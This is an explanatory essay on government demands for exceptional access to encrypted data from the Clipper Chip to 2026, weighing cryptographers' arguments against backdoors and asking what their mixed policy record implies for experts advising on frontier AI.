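# When expert consensus prevails: the encryption policy disputes since 1993 and what they imply for AI safety advocates

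## Encryption and the demand for government access

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret value, can read it. For much of the twentieth century, almost nobody but governments, armies and intelligence services had strong encryption. In 1976 the researchers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a method that let strangers communicate privately over an open network, and strong encryption has since spread to banking, phone storage and everyday chat. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) tells that story from the side of encryption's defenders. Police could once have a telephone company tap a line, but now they often receive data that nobody outside the conversation can read.

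Since 1993, governments have repeatedly sought "exceptional access", a built-in way for authorities to read encrypted data, usually under a warrant. Opponents call it a backdoor. Most cryptographers have advised against it, chiefly because they expect criminals and foreign spies to find it too. Governments have sometimes taken this advice and sometimes gone ahead anyway. This mixed record is relevant to people who want governments to act on the risks of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time), because they are also asking politicians to accept a technical judgement.

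### How a key works, and who holds it

Suppose Anna wants to send Ben the words MEET AT SIX. They agree beforehand to shift every letter three places along the alphabet, so Anna sends PHHW DW VLA. The method is shifting letters, and the key is the number three. An eavesdropper who knows the method but not the key has to guess, which here takes at most 25 tries. Modern ciphers also use a public method and a secret key, but the method is far better and the key far longer. A key of 128 ones and zeros has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and a machine that tried a billion billion of them every second would need about ten trillion years to try them all.

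Anna and Ben still have to agree on the key. If they have never met, anyone listening on the line could copy the key as they exchange it. Diffie and Hellman solved this by giving each person two linked keys. Ben's phone creates a public key, which he can give to anybody, and a private key, which stays on the phone. Only the private key can decrypt what Anna encrypts with the public key. In practice, messaging apps use this kind of mathematics to agree on a new shared key between the two phones, then use that key to encrypt the conversation.

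Whether the police can get a readable message from a company depends on who holds the keys. Many services encrypt Anna's message on its way to the company's computers, decrypt it there, and encrypt it again before sending it to Ben. A thief on the café's wireless network cannot read it, but the company can, and a court can order the company to hand over the text. With end-to-end encryption, only Anna and Ben hold the keys. The company carries the scrambled text, PHHW DW VLA, from one phone to the other and cannot read it. A detective with a valid warrant can get the scrambled text from the company, and often some record of who contacted whom and when, but not the original message, MEET AT SIX.

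*Telekommunikationsüberwachung am Scheideweg* (Klauser, Albert and colleagues, 2026) describes how end-to-end encryption affects wiretapping under German law. Operators must supply a copy of a suspect's traffic at a handover point. They can still do this when the traffic is end-to-end encrypted, but the police cannot read the content because readable text exists only on the devices at either end.

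Stored data works the same way. By default, Apple keeps the keys to customers' iCloud backups and photos in its own data centres, so it can answer a warrant. Customers who turn on an optional feature, Advanced Data Protection, move the keys for most of that data to their own devices. Apple then cannot read it even when it receives a lawful request (Martin, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, 2026). Apple holds the keys to mail, contacts and calendars either way, according to the anoni.net community's *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026).

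### Four forms of access

Under key escrow, the government or another third party holds a copy of the decryption key. The standard example is the Clipper Chip, which the Clinton administration announced in April 1993 for use in telephones. Each chip had its own permanent key. Crypto Museum's *Clipper Chip* describes how the government planned to guard against misuse by splitting that key into two parts and giving one to each of two federal agencies. Neither part was useful alone. Rebuilding the key required comparing the parts digit by digit and writing a 1 wherever they differed, so that 0110 and 1010 give 1100. At the start of a call, the chip also transmitted a 128-bit block, the Law Enforcement Access Field, containing what agents needed to work out the key for that call. Agents with a warrant would obtain both parts, rebuild the chip's key and use it on the block to decrypt the conversation.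 In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, published a flaw that let a user disable the escrow and keep the encryption. Later American proposals replaced the chip with software and the two agencies with certified private key-holders.

A government can also leave the keys with a company and order it to remain able to use them. Britain does this with the technical capability notice, an order under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 that requires a company to maintain the ability to help investigators obtain data. A company whose product puts the keys on customers' devices can comply only by taking the keys back or withdrawing the product. Apple withdrew Advanced Data Protection in Britain in February 2025. The government would neither confirm nor deny that it had served a notice until November 2026, when the Investigatory Powers Tribunal ruled that it had not shown that confirmation would harm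 national security (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson 2026).

The hidden extra participant, which opponents nicknamed the ghost, comes from a 2018 essay on the website Lawfare by Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, two officials of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ. When Anna writes to a group chat, her phone fetches the members' public keys from the company's server and encrypts the message so that each member can read it. She usually relies on the company for the list of members. If the company adds a detective's key and suppresses the notice that normally announces a new member, Anna's phone encrypts the message for the detective too. The cipher remains unbroken, but the company has misled Anna about who is in the chat. Levy and Robinson compared this to the clips that engineers used to attach to a telephone line. As Martin notes, they also expected that the details of such a scheme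 would probably become public, and that criminals would not simply switch services when they did.

Client-side scanning means checking content on the user's own device, before encryption or after decryption. Most recent proposals aim it at child sexual abuse material (CSAM). To detect images that investigators have already confirmed as abuse, the phone computes a fingerprint of each picture its owner sends, a short string of digits that stays nearly the same if someone resizes or recompresses the picture. It compares the fingerprint with lists maintained by child-protection organisations, and a match leads to a report. New images are not on these lists, so to find them the phone has to run a classifier, a statistical model trained on examples, which estimates how likely it is that a picture shows abuse. Someone must choose the score at which the software reports the owner, and lowering that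 threshold catches more abuse but also flags more innocent family photographs. Classifiers can also check text for signs of grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online with the intent of abuse.

Companies already run such checks on their own servers for messages that are not end-to-end encrypted. The anoni.net community's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026) cites the view of the Internet Watch Foundation, a British child-protection body, that matching known images is effective and preserves privacy. With end-to-end encryption, only the users' devices hold the keys, which is why the checks would have to move onto phones. The European Commission's draft regulation of 2022 would have let a court or an independent authority order a service to detect abuse images and grooming. Klauser and colleagues point out that it left the choice of technology to the provider and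 made no exception for end-to-end encryption. The provider of an encrypted messenger could obey such an order only by scanning on the device or by giving up the encryption.

### What encryption costs investigators

In most democracies a judge can let the police search a house, open a parcel or bug a car, and investigators ask why a phone should be out of reach. A British government spokesperson made this argument after the tribunal's ruling, adding that decisions about public safety belong to elected governments and independent judges, not to company boardrooms. An earlier version of it appears in a passage reprinted in MIT OpenCourseWare's *1994* (2005) by Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist and one of the Clipper Chip's best-known academic supporters. She warned that the scramblers its opponents preferred would put all communications beyond lawful interception. When Apple and Google announced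 in 2014 that their phones would encrypt data by default, James Comey, then director of the FBI, complained that this would let people "place themselves beyond the law".

Canadian police made the same complaint in 2026 about Bill C-22, which was meant to help them. The bill compels a provider to decrypt only if the provider supplied the encryption and holds the key, which exempts end-to-end services. *Is Compromise on Encryption Possible?* (Geist, 2026) quotes Thomas Carrique, head of the Ontario Provincial Police, as saying the bill would leave his officers "hindered in our ability to prevent and solve crime". Geist, a law professor, criticizes the bill from the other side. His *I Obviously Believe It Can* (2026) records the Senate's refusal in December to add an explicit protection for encryption.

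The size of the loss is much harder to establish. The British statement gave no figure. In January 2018 the FBI's director, Christopher Wray, said that agents had failed to get into 7,775 devices in the previous fiscal year despite having legal authority to search them. That May the *Washington Post* reported that the FBI had counted many devices more than once and that the real number was probably between 1,000 and 2,000. The FBI blamed programming errors. Even an accurate count would not show how many of the devices held evidence that agents could not find elsewhere.

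Figures on child abuse are similarly hard to interpret. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house to which platforms report suspected child sexual abuse material, received 36.2 million reports in 2023 and 20.5 million in 2024. Part of the fall occurred because platforms had begun to bundle copies of one widely shared item into a single report. Counted by incident, the 2024 total was 29.2 million. The Center linked part of the remaining fall to end-to-end encryption, which Meta had begun to make the default on Messenger in December 2023. This is probably the best evidence that encryption deprives investigators of information they used to have. But a report is only a tip, and the totals do not show how many of the missing reports would have led to an arrest.

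Critics of exceptional access reply that the police can instead seize an unlocked phone, obtain records of contacts, or hack the device. German law, for instance, lets police install software on a suspect's phone that captures messages in readable form, though the Federal Constitutional Court struck down that power for some offences in June 2025. Investigators answer that hacking is slow and expensive and works only on some models. They have a stronger answer in child abuse cases, because all of these methods require a suspect and the police often learn of one from a platform's report.

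The best-known case is Apple's dispute with the FBI in 2016. In December 2015 a married couple shot dead fourteen people in San Bernardino, California, and died in a gunfight with the police. The FBI recovered the husband's work iPhone but not the passcode, and agents feared that the phone would erase its data after ten wrong guesses. In February 2016 a federal magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would remove the limit, so that a machine could try every passcode. Apple refused, saying that the tool would endanger other iPhones and that more such orders would follow. The facts were about as favorable to the government as they could be, since it had a warrant, the suspect was dead, and the county that owned the phone had consented. On 28 March the Justice Department dropped the case because an outside party had given the FBI another way to unlock the phone. No higher court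 ruled on the order. The department's inspector general found in 2018 that the FBI had gone to court before all of its own technical staff had looked for a solution.

### Main episodes, 1993 to December 2026

| Date | Place | Episode |
|---|---|---|
| 1993–1999 | United States | The White House proposes the Clipper Chip, then software key escrow, and gives up both; in 1999 it lifts nearly all export limits on retail encryption. |
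| February–March 2016 | United States | A judge orders Apple to help unlock an attacker's iPhone; the FBI gets in by other means and the case ends. |
| December 2018 | Australia | Parliament passes the Assistance and Access Act, which lets agencies order companies to help but not to build in a "systemic weakness". |
| August 2021–December 2022 | Worldwide | Apple announces that iPhones will check photos bound for iCloud against known CSAM, postpones the plan and abandons it. |
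| May 2022 onwards | European Union | The Commission proposes orders to detect CSAM, including on encrypted services; by late November 2026 negotiators have provisionally excluded end-to-end encrypted content, as *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* reports, and plan to meet again on 8 December. |
| October 2023 | United Kingdom | The Online Safety Act becomes law; the regulator Ofcom may require services, private messaging included, to use accredited technology to find CSAM. |
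| Early 2025 onwards | United Kingdom | The government orders Apple to keep access to iCloud data; Carmichael and colleagues confirm a notice on 19 November 2026, with a hearing on its legality likely in the first half of 2027. |
| March 2025 | France | The National Assembly votes down a clause in a drug-trafficking bill that would have made messaging services give investigators readable messages. |
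| June–December 2026 | Canada | The House of Commons passes Bill C-22 on 18 June; the Senate passes it with amendments on 3 December, by 58 votes to 6 according to Geist, and returns it to the Commons. |

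## What counts as expert consensus, and what counts as prevailing

In the encryption disputes, "experts agree" can mean several things. If a government wants key escrow for every messaging service, cryptographers might agree that the store of copied keys gives thieves something new to steal, which is a technical fact about the design. They might agree that a serious theft is likely, which is a judgement about the size of the risk. Or they might agree that the government should drop the plan because the harm would outweigh the benefit to the police, which is a policy verdict.

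Suppose a store of decryption keys covers 50 million people. If thieves have a 1 in 100 chance each year of copying all of it, then on average 500,000 people a year have their messages exposed. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the average is 5,000. A cryptographer can show that the chance is above zero, sometimes by breaking in, but choosing between the two figures is much harder because few such stores have existed. The policy decision also depends on how many crimes the keys would solve, which the police know more about. It depends too on how many exposed conversations are acceptable in return for solving a kidnapping, and a professor of mathematics has no more authority on that question than a voter or a minister.

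Experts have the most authority on technical facts, which others can check, and the least on policy judgments. Dorothy Denning could have accepted every flaw Matt Blaze found in the Clipper Chip and still wanted a better version, because her main concern was the loss of wiretaps.

Some opponents of key escrow deliberately kept to the technical question. For *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, Jarvis and Martin interviewed participants in the American dispute of the 1990s. One of them, Jim Dempsey of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a campaign group with industry funding, recalled that the inventors of public-key cryptography put civil liberties aside and asked only whether escrow would work. But their joint report of 1997 also judged how large the harm would be, predicting "substantial sacrifices in security". Dempsey thought the report stopped officials from simply asking the public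 to trust them.

### Who has to agree

Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, defines scientific consensus as general agreement among a field's experts, based on rigorous evidence accumulated over time. He adds that the process for reaching it should be open to the field's scientists and free of outside coercion. His model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Governments and organisations nominate its authors, who reach agreement through debate instead of voting. Where they cannot agree, they express the uncertainty in standard terms tied to numerical likelihoods and publish dissenting comments. Bommasani found no established process of this kind for AI policy, though he wrote before the United Nations formed its scientific panel on AI.

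Cryptographers have no formal process for establishing consensus, and those who write joint reports choose themselves. The National Research Council's 1996 study came closer to such a process. Congress ordered it, and its committee included former security officials as well as technical experts. The study recommended that no law bar any form of encryption inside the United States, and that the government relax export controls but not abolish them. Many cryptographers wanted those controls abolished.

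Intelligence agencies employ many cryptographers who cannot publish their views, so a claim of consensus on encryption covers only the researchers who do publish. Nearly all of them agree that exceptional access adds risk. They also widely agree that no government should ever accept that risk, but this agreement rests partly on values that many of them share.

### How expert advice reaches policymakers

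The standard account of expert influence comes from the political scientist Peter Haas, whose *Introduction* (1992) calls a network of recognised specialists an epistemic community if its members share values, beliefs about cause and effect, tests for what counts as knowledge, and a policy aim. Academic cryptographers fit this definition quite well, and their test of validity is unusually strict because anyone can try to break a published system.

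Because cryptographers share values, they can be accused of being a privacy lobby with mathematical expertise. Haas offers a test. If new findings undermined an epistemic community's causal beliefs, its members would withdraw from the debate, while an interest group would carry on. His example is whaling, where he separates the scientists who studied whales from both the industry's managers and the environmental campaigners. For cryptographers, such a finding would be an escrow system that survived years of public attack. Nobody has built one, so the test remains hypothetical.

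According to Haas, officials turn to specialists when they are uncertain, often after a crisis. Sometimes they want to know what will happen, and sometimes they want support for a decision they have already made, or someone to blame if it fails. Specialists gain lasting influence when they hold posts inside the government. Outside cryptographers mostly held no such posts. Richard George, a former technical director at the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, told Jarvis and Martin that these cryptographers had influenced the government's technical staff more than its policymakers.

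Haas also cites earlier studies that found scientists had a slight and short-lived effect on American policy. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, complains that most later research was limited to single case studies of groups of scientists. One success cannot show whether the experts caused the result or merely agreed with it.

Two other theories give experts a smaller role. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), John Kingdon described three streams that run largely separately: the problems officials notice, the solutions specialists develop, and politics, such as elections and the public mood. A proposal has its best chance when the streams meet, in what he called a policy window. The San Bernardino shooting opened one for exceptional access. Experts rarely open windows, but they can affect which solutions look workable when one opens.

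Paul Sabatier's 1988 advocacy coalition framework groups officials, companies, researchers and journalists by shared belief. In this framework, coalition members seldom give up their central aims, though over a decade or more they may learn to pursue them differently. Police officials who accept a cryptographer's objection will therefore probably redesign their proposal and try again. The shift in proposals from escrowed chips to hidden chat participants and scanning on phones fits that prediction.

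Experiments give more direct evidence that politicians listen. Lee (2021), in *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?*, gave American state and local policymakers established expert findings on three disputed policies, and they moved towards the findings whether or not these suited their party. Hicks, Bondi and colleagues (2024), in *Reproducing Do Policymakers Listen to Experts?*, repeated the analysis with Lee's code and got nearly identical results. Daniel Bergan and three colleagues describe a separate experiment in Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?*, in which 232 elected local officials read strong or weak evidence about policies such as rent control. Strong evidence raised their support by about one point on a seven-point scale, and weak evidence barely moved it. Adam Zelizer briefed state legislators on pending bills and measured their actions as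 well as their survey answers. Grossmann interviews him in *When policymakers follow informed expertise* about how the briefings led legislators to sponsor legislation.

These results count against the view that politicians ignore evidence, but cryptographers face a harder task than the experiments tested, because they ask officials to refuse a power that the officials' own police and intelligence services want. Bergan and his colleagues warn that partisan pressure may be stronger in high-profile debates. The experiments also tested findings and briefings, so they provide little evidence about whether an open letter with hundreds of signatures changes a vote.

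### Matching the advice and causing the outcome

Experts prevail when the outcome matches their advice and their advice helped to bring it about. The American government gave up key escrow, as cryptographers had urged, but Jarvis and Martin conclude that the software industry's fear of losing foreign customers was decisive. The cryptographers may still have contributed, for instance if foreign customers distrusted escrow partly because cryptographers had explained its flaws. Expert advice need not be decisive to count, but there has to be some reason to think that the outcome would have been different, or would have come later, without it.

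Haas and his co-authors looked for expert influence on policy by comparing policymakers' beliefs over time, and countries where experts were active with countries where they were not. The wording of an amendment can also show whether its drafters took up an expert objection. Participants' memories help, but Jarvis and Martin warn that former officials and activists may be protecting their reputations.

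A dispute can end in several ways, and some of them match the advice only in part.

| Outcome | Example | Match with the experts' advice |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal withdrawn | Apple abandons its plan to scan photos, December 2022 | Full, unless someone revives the plan |
| Voted down | The French National Assembly rejects access to encrypted messages, March 2025 | Full, with the same caveat |
| Amended | EU negotiators provisionally exclude end-to-end encrypted content from scanning, November 2026 | Depends on the final text |
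| Enacted but unused | Britain passes the Online Safety Act in October 2023, after ministers say Ofcom will order scanning only when it is technically feasible | Matches in practice while the power lies idle |
| Enacted and used | Britain serves Apple with a notice over iCloud data | None |
| Lost in law, obtained by other means | The White House gives up key escrow, and the NSA later weakens encryption in secret | Matches in law; in practice it depends on the means |

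It can be hard to tell whether a power is unused. A company may change a product to avoid an order that never comes, and an order may be kept secret, as Apple's officially was until November 2026.

### The NSA's secret alternative

In September 2013 the *Guardian*, the *New York Times* and ProPublica described BULLRUN, an NSA programme to defeat encryption, using documents that the former contractor Edward Snowden had leaked. One budget document described a project, costing about $250 million a year, to influence the design of commercial products, in part covertly. Its aims included inserting vulnerabilities into encryption systems and influencing technical standards. The *Times* presented this as the NSA getting by stealth what it had failed to get openly in the 1990s.

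The best-known example is Dual_EC, a random number generator. When Anna's phone creates a key, it needs numbers that nobody can guess. A generator produces them from a secret internal value called the state. The American standards agency NIST included Dual_EC, which the NSA had promoted, in a 2006 standard.

The standard specifies two points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. Multiplying a point on the curve by a number is easy, but working out the number from the result is infeasible. If the current state is s, the generator calculates sQ and releases all but 16 bits of that point's x-coordinate as its random output. It then calculates sP, whose x-coordinate becomes the next state.

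This is safe only if nobody knows how P and Q are related. Suppose whoever chose them kept a number d for which P = dQ. An eavesdropper who has d and sees one output can try all 65,536 values of the missing 16 bits to find sQ. Multiplying by d gives d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP, which reveals the next state. A little more output shows which guess was right. From then on the eavesdropper can predict every number the generator produces, including those used in Anna's keys.

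Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed this out in August 2007. The NSA has never admitted to having d. But in September 2013 the *Times* reported that internal memos appeared to confirm the agency had engineered the weakness, and NIST advised people to stop using the generator that month. In December Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make Dual_EC the default in one of its software kits. RSA denied knowingly putting a backdoor in its products.

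Two years later the equipment maker Juniper discovered unauthorised code in its firewalls, which also used Dual_EC. Researchers found that an intruder had replaced the Q in Juniper's software with a different one, which would let anyone who knew the matching d decrypt customers' traffic. Opponents of exceptional access had long warned that someone else could take over a deliberate weakness.

The cryptographers' victory in the 1990s was smaller than it looked. They kept mandatory escrow out of American law, and the police never got the guaranteed access they had asked for, but the government still found ways to weaken encryption. It is unclear whether the government's defeat on escrow caused the secret programme, since an agency that had won on escrow might still have wanted the programme.

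### Hacking as the recommended alternative

Some cryptographers had proposed an alternative for the police. In *Lawful Hacking* (2014), Steven Bellovin, Matt Blaze, Sandy Clark and Susan Landau argued that phones and computers already contain many accidental flaws, and that police with a warrant could use one against a suspect's device instead of having a new flaw built into everyone's. They wanted investigators to report each flaw to the manufacturer, reasoning that repairs take long enough for the police to use the flaw in the meantime.

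The FBI followed roughly the first half of this advice in the San Bernardino case. It paid an outside party to get into the phone, then said it could not submit the method for a government review of whether to tell Apple, because it had not bought the technical details. In 2020 the research group Upturn counted more than 2,000 American law enforcement agencies that had bought similar tools for extracting data from phones.

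The outcome partly matches the advice, but there is little sign that the advice caused it. Police had warrants for phones they couldn't unlock, and companies were selling tools that worked. Hacking also divides the experts more than escrow does, because an agency that relies on a flaw has a reason to leave it open. The WannaCry attack of 2017, which disrupted British hospitals, spread through a Windows flaw using a tool that the NSA had developed and lost control of. Someone can think hacking is less dangerous than escrow and still oppose both.

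### Instagram's decision in 2026

In 2019 Meta promised to extend end-to-end encryption across its messaging services. It made encryption the default on Messenger but only an option on Instagram. In March 2026 it changed Instagram's terms to say it would withdraw the option, and on 8 May it switched the feature off worldwide, according to the BBC's *Instagram privacy tech is turned off today*. No public law or court order required Meta to do this.

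Open Terms Archive's *Built to fail* records Meta's explanation that "very few people were opting in". The Global Encryption Coalition (2026), an alliance of more than 500 members that promotes encryption, replied that users had to turn the feature on separately for every chat. Low uptake under those conditions is weak evidence that people did not want the feature.

Meta was also under legal pressure. When it announced the change, a jury in New Mexico was hearing the state's claim that the company had misled young users about the risks of its platforms. Schneier's *New Mexico's Meta Ruling and Encryption* quotes the writer Mike Masnick, who says the state's attorney general used Messenger's encryption as evidence against Meta. Gioino's *Your Instagram DMs are no longer encrypted* (2026) points to the Take It Down Act, a US law that gives platforms 48 hours to remove intimate images published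 without the consent of the person shown. Enforcement began eleven days after Meta turned off the encryption, and the head of a security company told Gioino that encryption made compliance harder. None of this proves why Meta acted. Child-protection groups that had long opposed the encryption welcomed the result.

The cryptographers' advice did not prevail here, and there was no government proposal for them to defeat. An account of laws alone would omit this case, as well as Apple's decision to abandon photo scanning, where their advice prevailed.

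In August 2026, New Mexico's First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) required Meta to keep end-to-end encryption off New Mexico Instagram accounts for five years. Meta has said it will appeal, according to PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*. The judge refused the state's request to ban such encryption on Facebook, which few teenagers in New Mexico use. He also left WhatsApp's encryption alone, finding that its privacy benefits outweighed any risk to adolescents. That policy judgment agreed with the cryptographers', but he relied heavily on evidence that the main danger came from algorithms recommending children and adults to each other, which WhatsApp does not do.

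## The argument against exceptional access, premise by premise

Most of the cryptographers' case against exceptional access is in three joint reports, from 1997, 2015 and 2021. Ten people signed all three, including Whitfield Diffie, Matt Blaze and Ronald Rivest, a co-inventor of the RSA cipher. The reports are weaker evidence than three independent studies would be, because the same group developed a single position over 24 years.

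In 1997 the Clinton administration was promoting software escrow in place of the Clipper Chip. In *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption*, Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (1997) examined what law enforcement required of any escrow system, whatever its design. The government wanted secret access to both messages and stored files within two hours, at any time of day, and it wanted almost everyone to use the system. The eleven authors traced the main risks to those requirements. They neither endorsed nor condemned any particular proposal, and they wrote in the second edition (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 1998) that weighing the benefits against the costs was outside its scope.

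By 2015 James Comey and the British prime minister, David Cameron, were asking for access again. Neither had published a design, so Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2015), in *Keys Under Doormats*, worked through two cases of their own, an encrypted messaging app and a locked phone. The fifteen authors put more weight on forward secrecy, which companies were rapidly adopting, and on which governments would get access. They also went further on policy, writing that legislators should reject a mandate "out of hand" until somebody produced a concrete design and answered a long list of questions about it.

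*Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) responded to client-side scanning two months after Apple announced its plan to check photos on iPhones. Scanning needs no stored keys, so the fourteen authors had to make a mostly new argument. They concluded that scanning everyone's devices without suspicion "crosses a red line", a political judgment of the kind the 1997 group had avoided.

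The older argument, about access to keys and messages, has five premises:

1. Exceptional access makes a system more complex, and complexity brings flaws that attackers can use.
2. The stored keys, or the system that grants access, become a target worth great effort to attack.
3. Escrow of message keys means giving up forward secrecy, the practice of deleting keys after use.
4. No mechanism can serve only lawful requests from acceptable governments.
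5. Criminals can switch to tools that have no built-in access.

The group concludes from these premises that governments should not require exceptional access. This conclusion also depends on the judgement that the harm to ordinary users would exceed the gain to investigators.

### Complexity and flaws

Suppose a detective asks an escrow centre for the key to one telephone call. The staff must check that the detective and the court order are genuine, and that the order is still valid and covers this person and this call. They must then recover the right key, send it securely and record what they did. Abelson and colleagues counted more than 17,000 American law enforcement agencies that might make such requests, each expecting an answer within two hours. They added that most escrow designs up to then, including the NSA's, had turned out to have weaknesses.

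Even small systems are hard to get right. Abelson and colleagues gave the example of the Needham-Schroeder protocol, a short procedure by which two computers confirm each other's identity. Its inventors published it in 1978, and Gavin Lowe found a security flaw in it in 1995. Exceptional access would be harder to test than most features because the police would use it in secret.

But cloud backup and group video calls also add complexity, and nobody proposes to ban them. The premise therefore needs a reason to think that access is unusually dangerous or that its flaws would be unusually hard to remove. Ray Ozzie, a former chief software architect at Microsoft, tried to show the opposite with a design called CLEAR, which he presented at Columbia University in January 2018 (the meeting is described in a *Wired* article republished by Columbia Engineering).

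CLEAR applies only to phones in police possession. Each phone encrypts its own storage key with the manufacturer's public key and stores this wrapped key where it can be read without the passcode. An officer with a warrant makes the phone display the wrapped key and sends it to the manufacturer, which decrypts it with a closely guarded private key and sends back the storage key. The phone then opens and permanently stops accepting changes. This preserves the evidence and makes secret searches difficult, because the owner would notice that the phone no longer works.

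Eran Tromer, a cryptographer in the audience, found a serious flaw in about fifteen minutes. Thieves can steal an executive's locked phone, copy its wrapped key onto a second phone they have rigged, and leave the second phone for the police to seize. Officers get a warrant for the second phone, read the wrapped key from its screen and send it to the manufacturer. The manufacturer returns the storage key, the officers enter it, and the rigged phone transmits it to the thieves, who open the executive's phone.

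Ozzie said the flaw could be fixed. In *Ray Ozzie's crypto proposal*, Bellovin, Blaze and colleagues (2018) replied that fixing it would be challenging and that other flaws probably remained. A longer assessment, *Analysis of the CLEAR Protocol per the National Academies' Framework* (Bellovin, Blaze and colleagues, 2018), found the design too incomplete to judge on most points. It allowed that a safe version was possible, "though to us, not plausible".

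The episode supports the premise, since many cryptographers had seen this deliberately simple design and missed the flaw. But Tromer found it at a public talk, before anyone had built the system, and cryptographers improve ordinary ciphers through the same kind of criticism. No escrow design has gone through years of such criticism, so there is no evidence about how many dangerous flaws would remain afterward.

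### Keys worth stealing

A thief who steals an escrow agent's key may be able to read the messages of everyone the agent serves, not just one person's. The simplest design can make a breach worse, because every phone encrypts a copy of each message key to one agent's public key. Abelson and colleagues conceded that engineers might prove such a system secure under certain assumptions, but called it among the worst possible designs because one theft would expose everything.

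Dorothy Denning, an academic who defended the Clipper Chip, thought procedures could contain the danger. She was one of five outside specialists whom the government let examine the chip's secret cipher in 1993, and they found no significant risk of a shortcut that would break it. She argued that a corrupt official could do little alone, because each chip's key was split between two agencies and every use was recorded. The 1997 group answered that splitting keys at least doubles the agents' costs, and that someone still has to put the parts together quickly, at which point a thief could steal the whole key.

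That answer depends heavily on the two-hour deadline. A government willing to wait a week could require several officials to meet in one room, with the parts of the key kept offline until then. This would be useless for a kidnapping in progress but might work for a phone in an evidence locker.

Ozzie gave a different reply, that phone makers already guard signing keys, the secret values that prove a software update comes from the manufacturer, and could guard access keys the same way. Bellovin and colleagues answered that an access key is more useful to a thief because it opens a phone immediately, and that staff would need to use it many times a day. The point about frequent use seems stronger, since a thief with a signing key could also do great damage by sending out a false update.

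Companies already run some systems of this kind, such as Apple's default iCloud backups. Abelson and colleagues acknowledged that many firms keep spare keys to their employees' laptops, which works "tolerably well" within one company or country. They doubted that it could work for thousands of products and police forces across the world. Supporters of access can fairly reply that Apple's system is already worldwide, although Apple created Advanced Data Protection partly because some customers did not want the risk of Apple holding their keys.

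### Deleting keys after use

Anna's and Ben's phones can agree on a new key for each conversation and delete it afterwards. A spy who has recorded their encrypted traffic for five years and then steals Ben's long-term key still cannot read the old conversations, because their keys no longer exist. This property is called forward secrecy. Under escrow, each conversation carries a copy of its key that the escrow agent can unlock, and the agent must keep its own key for as long as the police may want to look back. If the spy steals that key, the spy can read all five years of conversations. Abelson and colleagues wrote that every known method of third-party escrow conflicts with forward secrecy.

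"Keys Under Doormats" also describes a problem with authenticated encryption, in which a single key both hides a message and proves that nobody has altered it. Anyone who holds a copy of the key can forge messages as well as read them. A defendant could then argue that the police, or someone who had stolen the key, wrote the incriminating text. Using separate keys would avoid this, but it would require more computation and create more chances for error.

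This premise is the firmest of the five, because it follows from what forward secrecy means, but it is also the narrowest. It does not count against CLEAR, because the key to a phone's stored photographs has to survive anyway for the owner to view them later. It also does not count against the hidden chat participant suggested by the GCHQ officials Levy and Robinson (2018) in *Principles for a More Informed Exceptional Access Debate*. They agreed with the cryptographers about escrow, calling a global key held by governments "catastrophically dumb". Under their proposal, a detective would join one chat under one warrant and receive only the messages sent from then on.

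Susan Landau replied to them in *Exceptional Access* (2018). Landau, who signed the 2015 and 2021 reports, praised their principles, in particular that access should not fundamentally change the trust between a company and its users, but argued that their proposal violated that one. To hide the detective, the company must either conceal how its system works or show users a false list of members. It must also change how the phones exchange keys, which makes the protocol more complex.

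She illustrated the loss of trust with a January 2017 *Guardian* article that wrongly reported a backdoor in WhatsApp. The article alarmed journalists and human rights workers, some of whom considered moving to less secure services. Outside experts could correct the story quickly because WhatsApp had published its design. If companies were known to hide participants on request, nobody outside the company could offer that reassurance.

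Levy and Robinson had pointed out that a dishonest company could already add a listener, and Landau did not deny this. The proposal would therefore have done only modest technical harm in 2018, and most of her objection was that the company would break its promise. The technical harm would be greater now, because WhatsApp and Apple introduced automatic checks in 2023 that help users detect a false key, and a company would have to defeat its own checks to hide the detective.

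### Which governments, and which requests

A decryption key works for anyone who holds it, whether the warrant is real or forged and whether the police are investigating a murder or hunting dissidents, so people and institutions must decide who may use it. Abelson and colleagues thought this might be the greatest obstacle. They asked whether a British developer whose app is used in China would have to give the Chinese police access. Building an American key into phones sold in the United States would not help American agents open a foreign visitor's phone, and an app that gave police access based on the user's location would fail whenever the user disguised it.

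The GCHQ officials Levy and Robinson proposed that the countries whose laws govern the companies set a minimum standard of privacy protection and oversight, and that companies refuse requests from governments that did not meet it. They suggested the American CLOUD Act of 2018, which lets approved foreign governments request data directly from American companies, as a possible model. They hoped the prospect of access might persuade some governments to improve.

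Bellovin and colleagues expected most other developed countries to copy an American law, and many countries to require unlocking centres within their own borders, just as some already require data to be stored there. The 2021 group cited two cases in which Apple had given way to governments. It moved its Chinese customers' iCloud data to centres controlled by a state-owned company, and it removed an opposition voting app from its Russian store.

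These cases show that companies comply with governments whose markets they want to keep. They also suggest that such governments don't need a Western precedent to make demands. A British or American mandate would matter most where a company can now truthfully say that it has no means of access, and it is hard to say how many countries that answer holds back. Scholars Strategy Network's *How to Think about Access by Law Enforcement to Encrypted Electronic Data* recognises that it is difficult to give access to American police but not Russian police, and adds that risks may be acceptable even if nobody can remove them.

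### Whether criminals would switch

Abelson and colleagues wrote that if American apps copied their keys to the American government, American criminals might buy their software from Russia. Preventing that could mean blocking foreign apps at the border. CLEAR has the same weakness, since a phone's owner can install an app that adds its own layer of encryption. Unlike the other premises, this one concerns how much the police would gain, a question the 1997 group had left aside.

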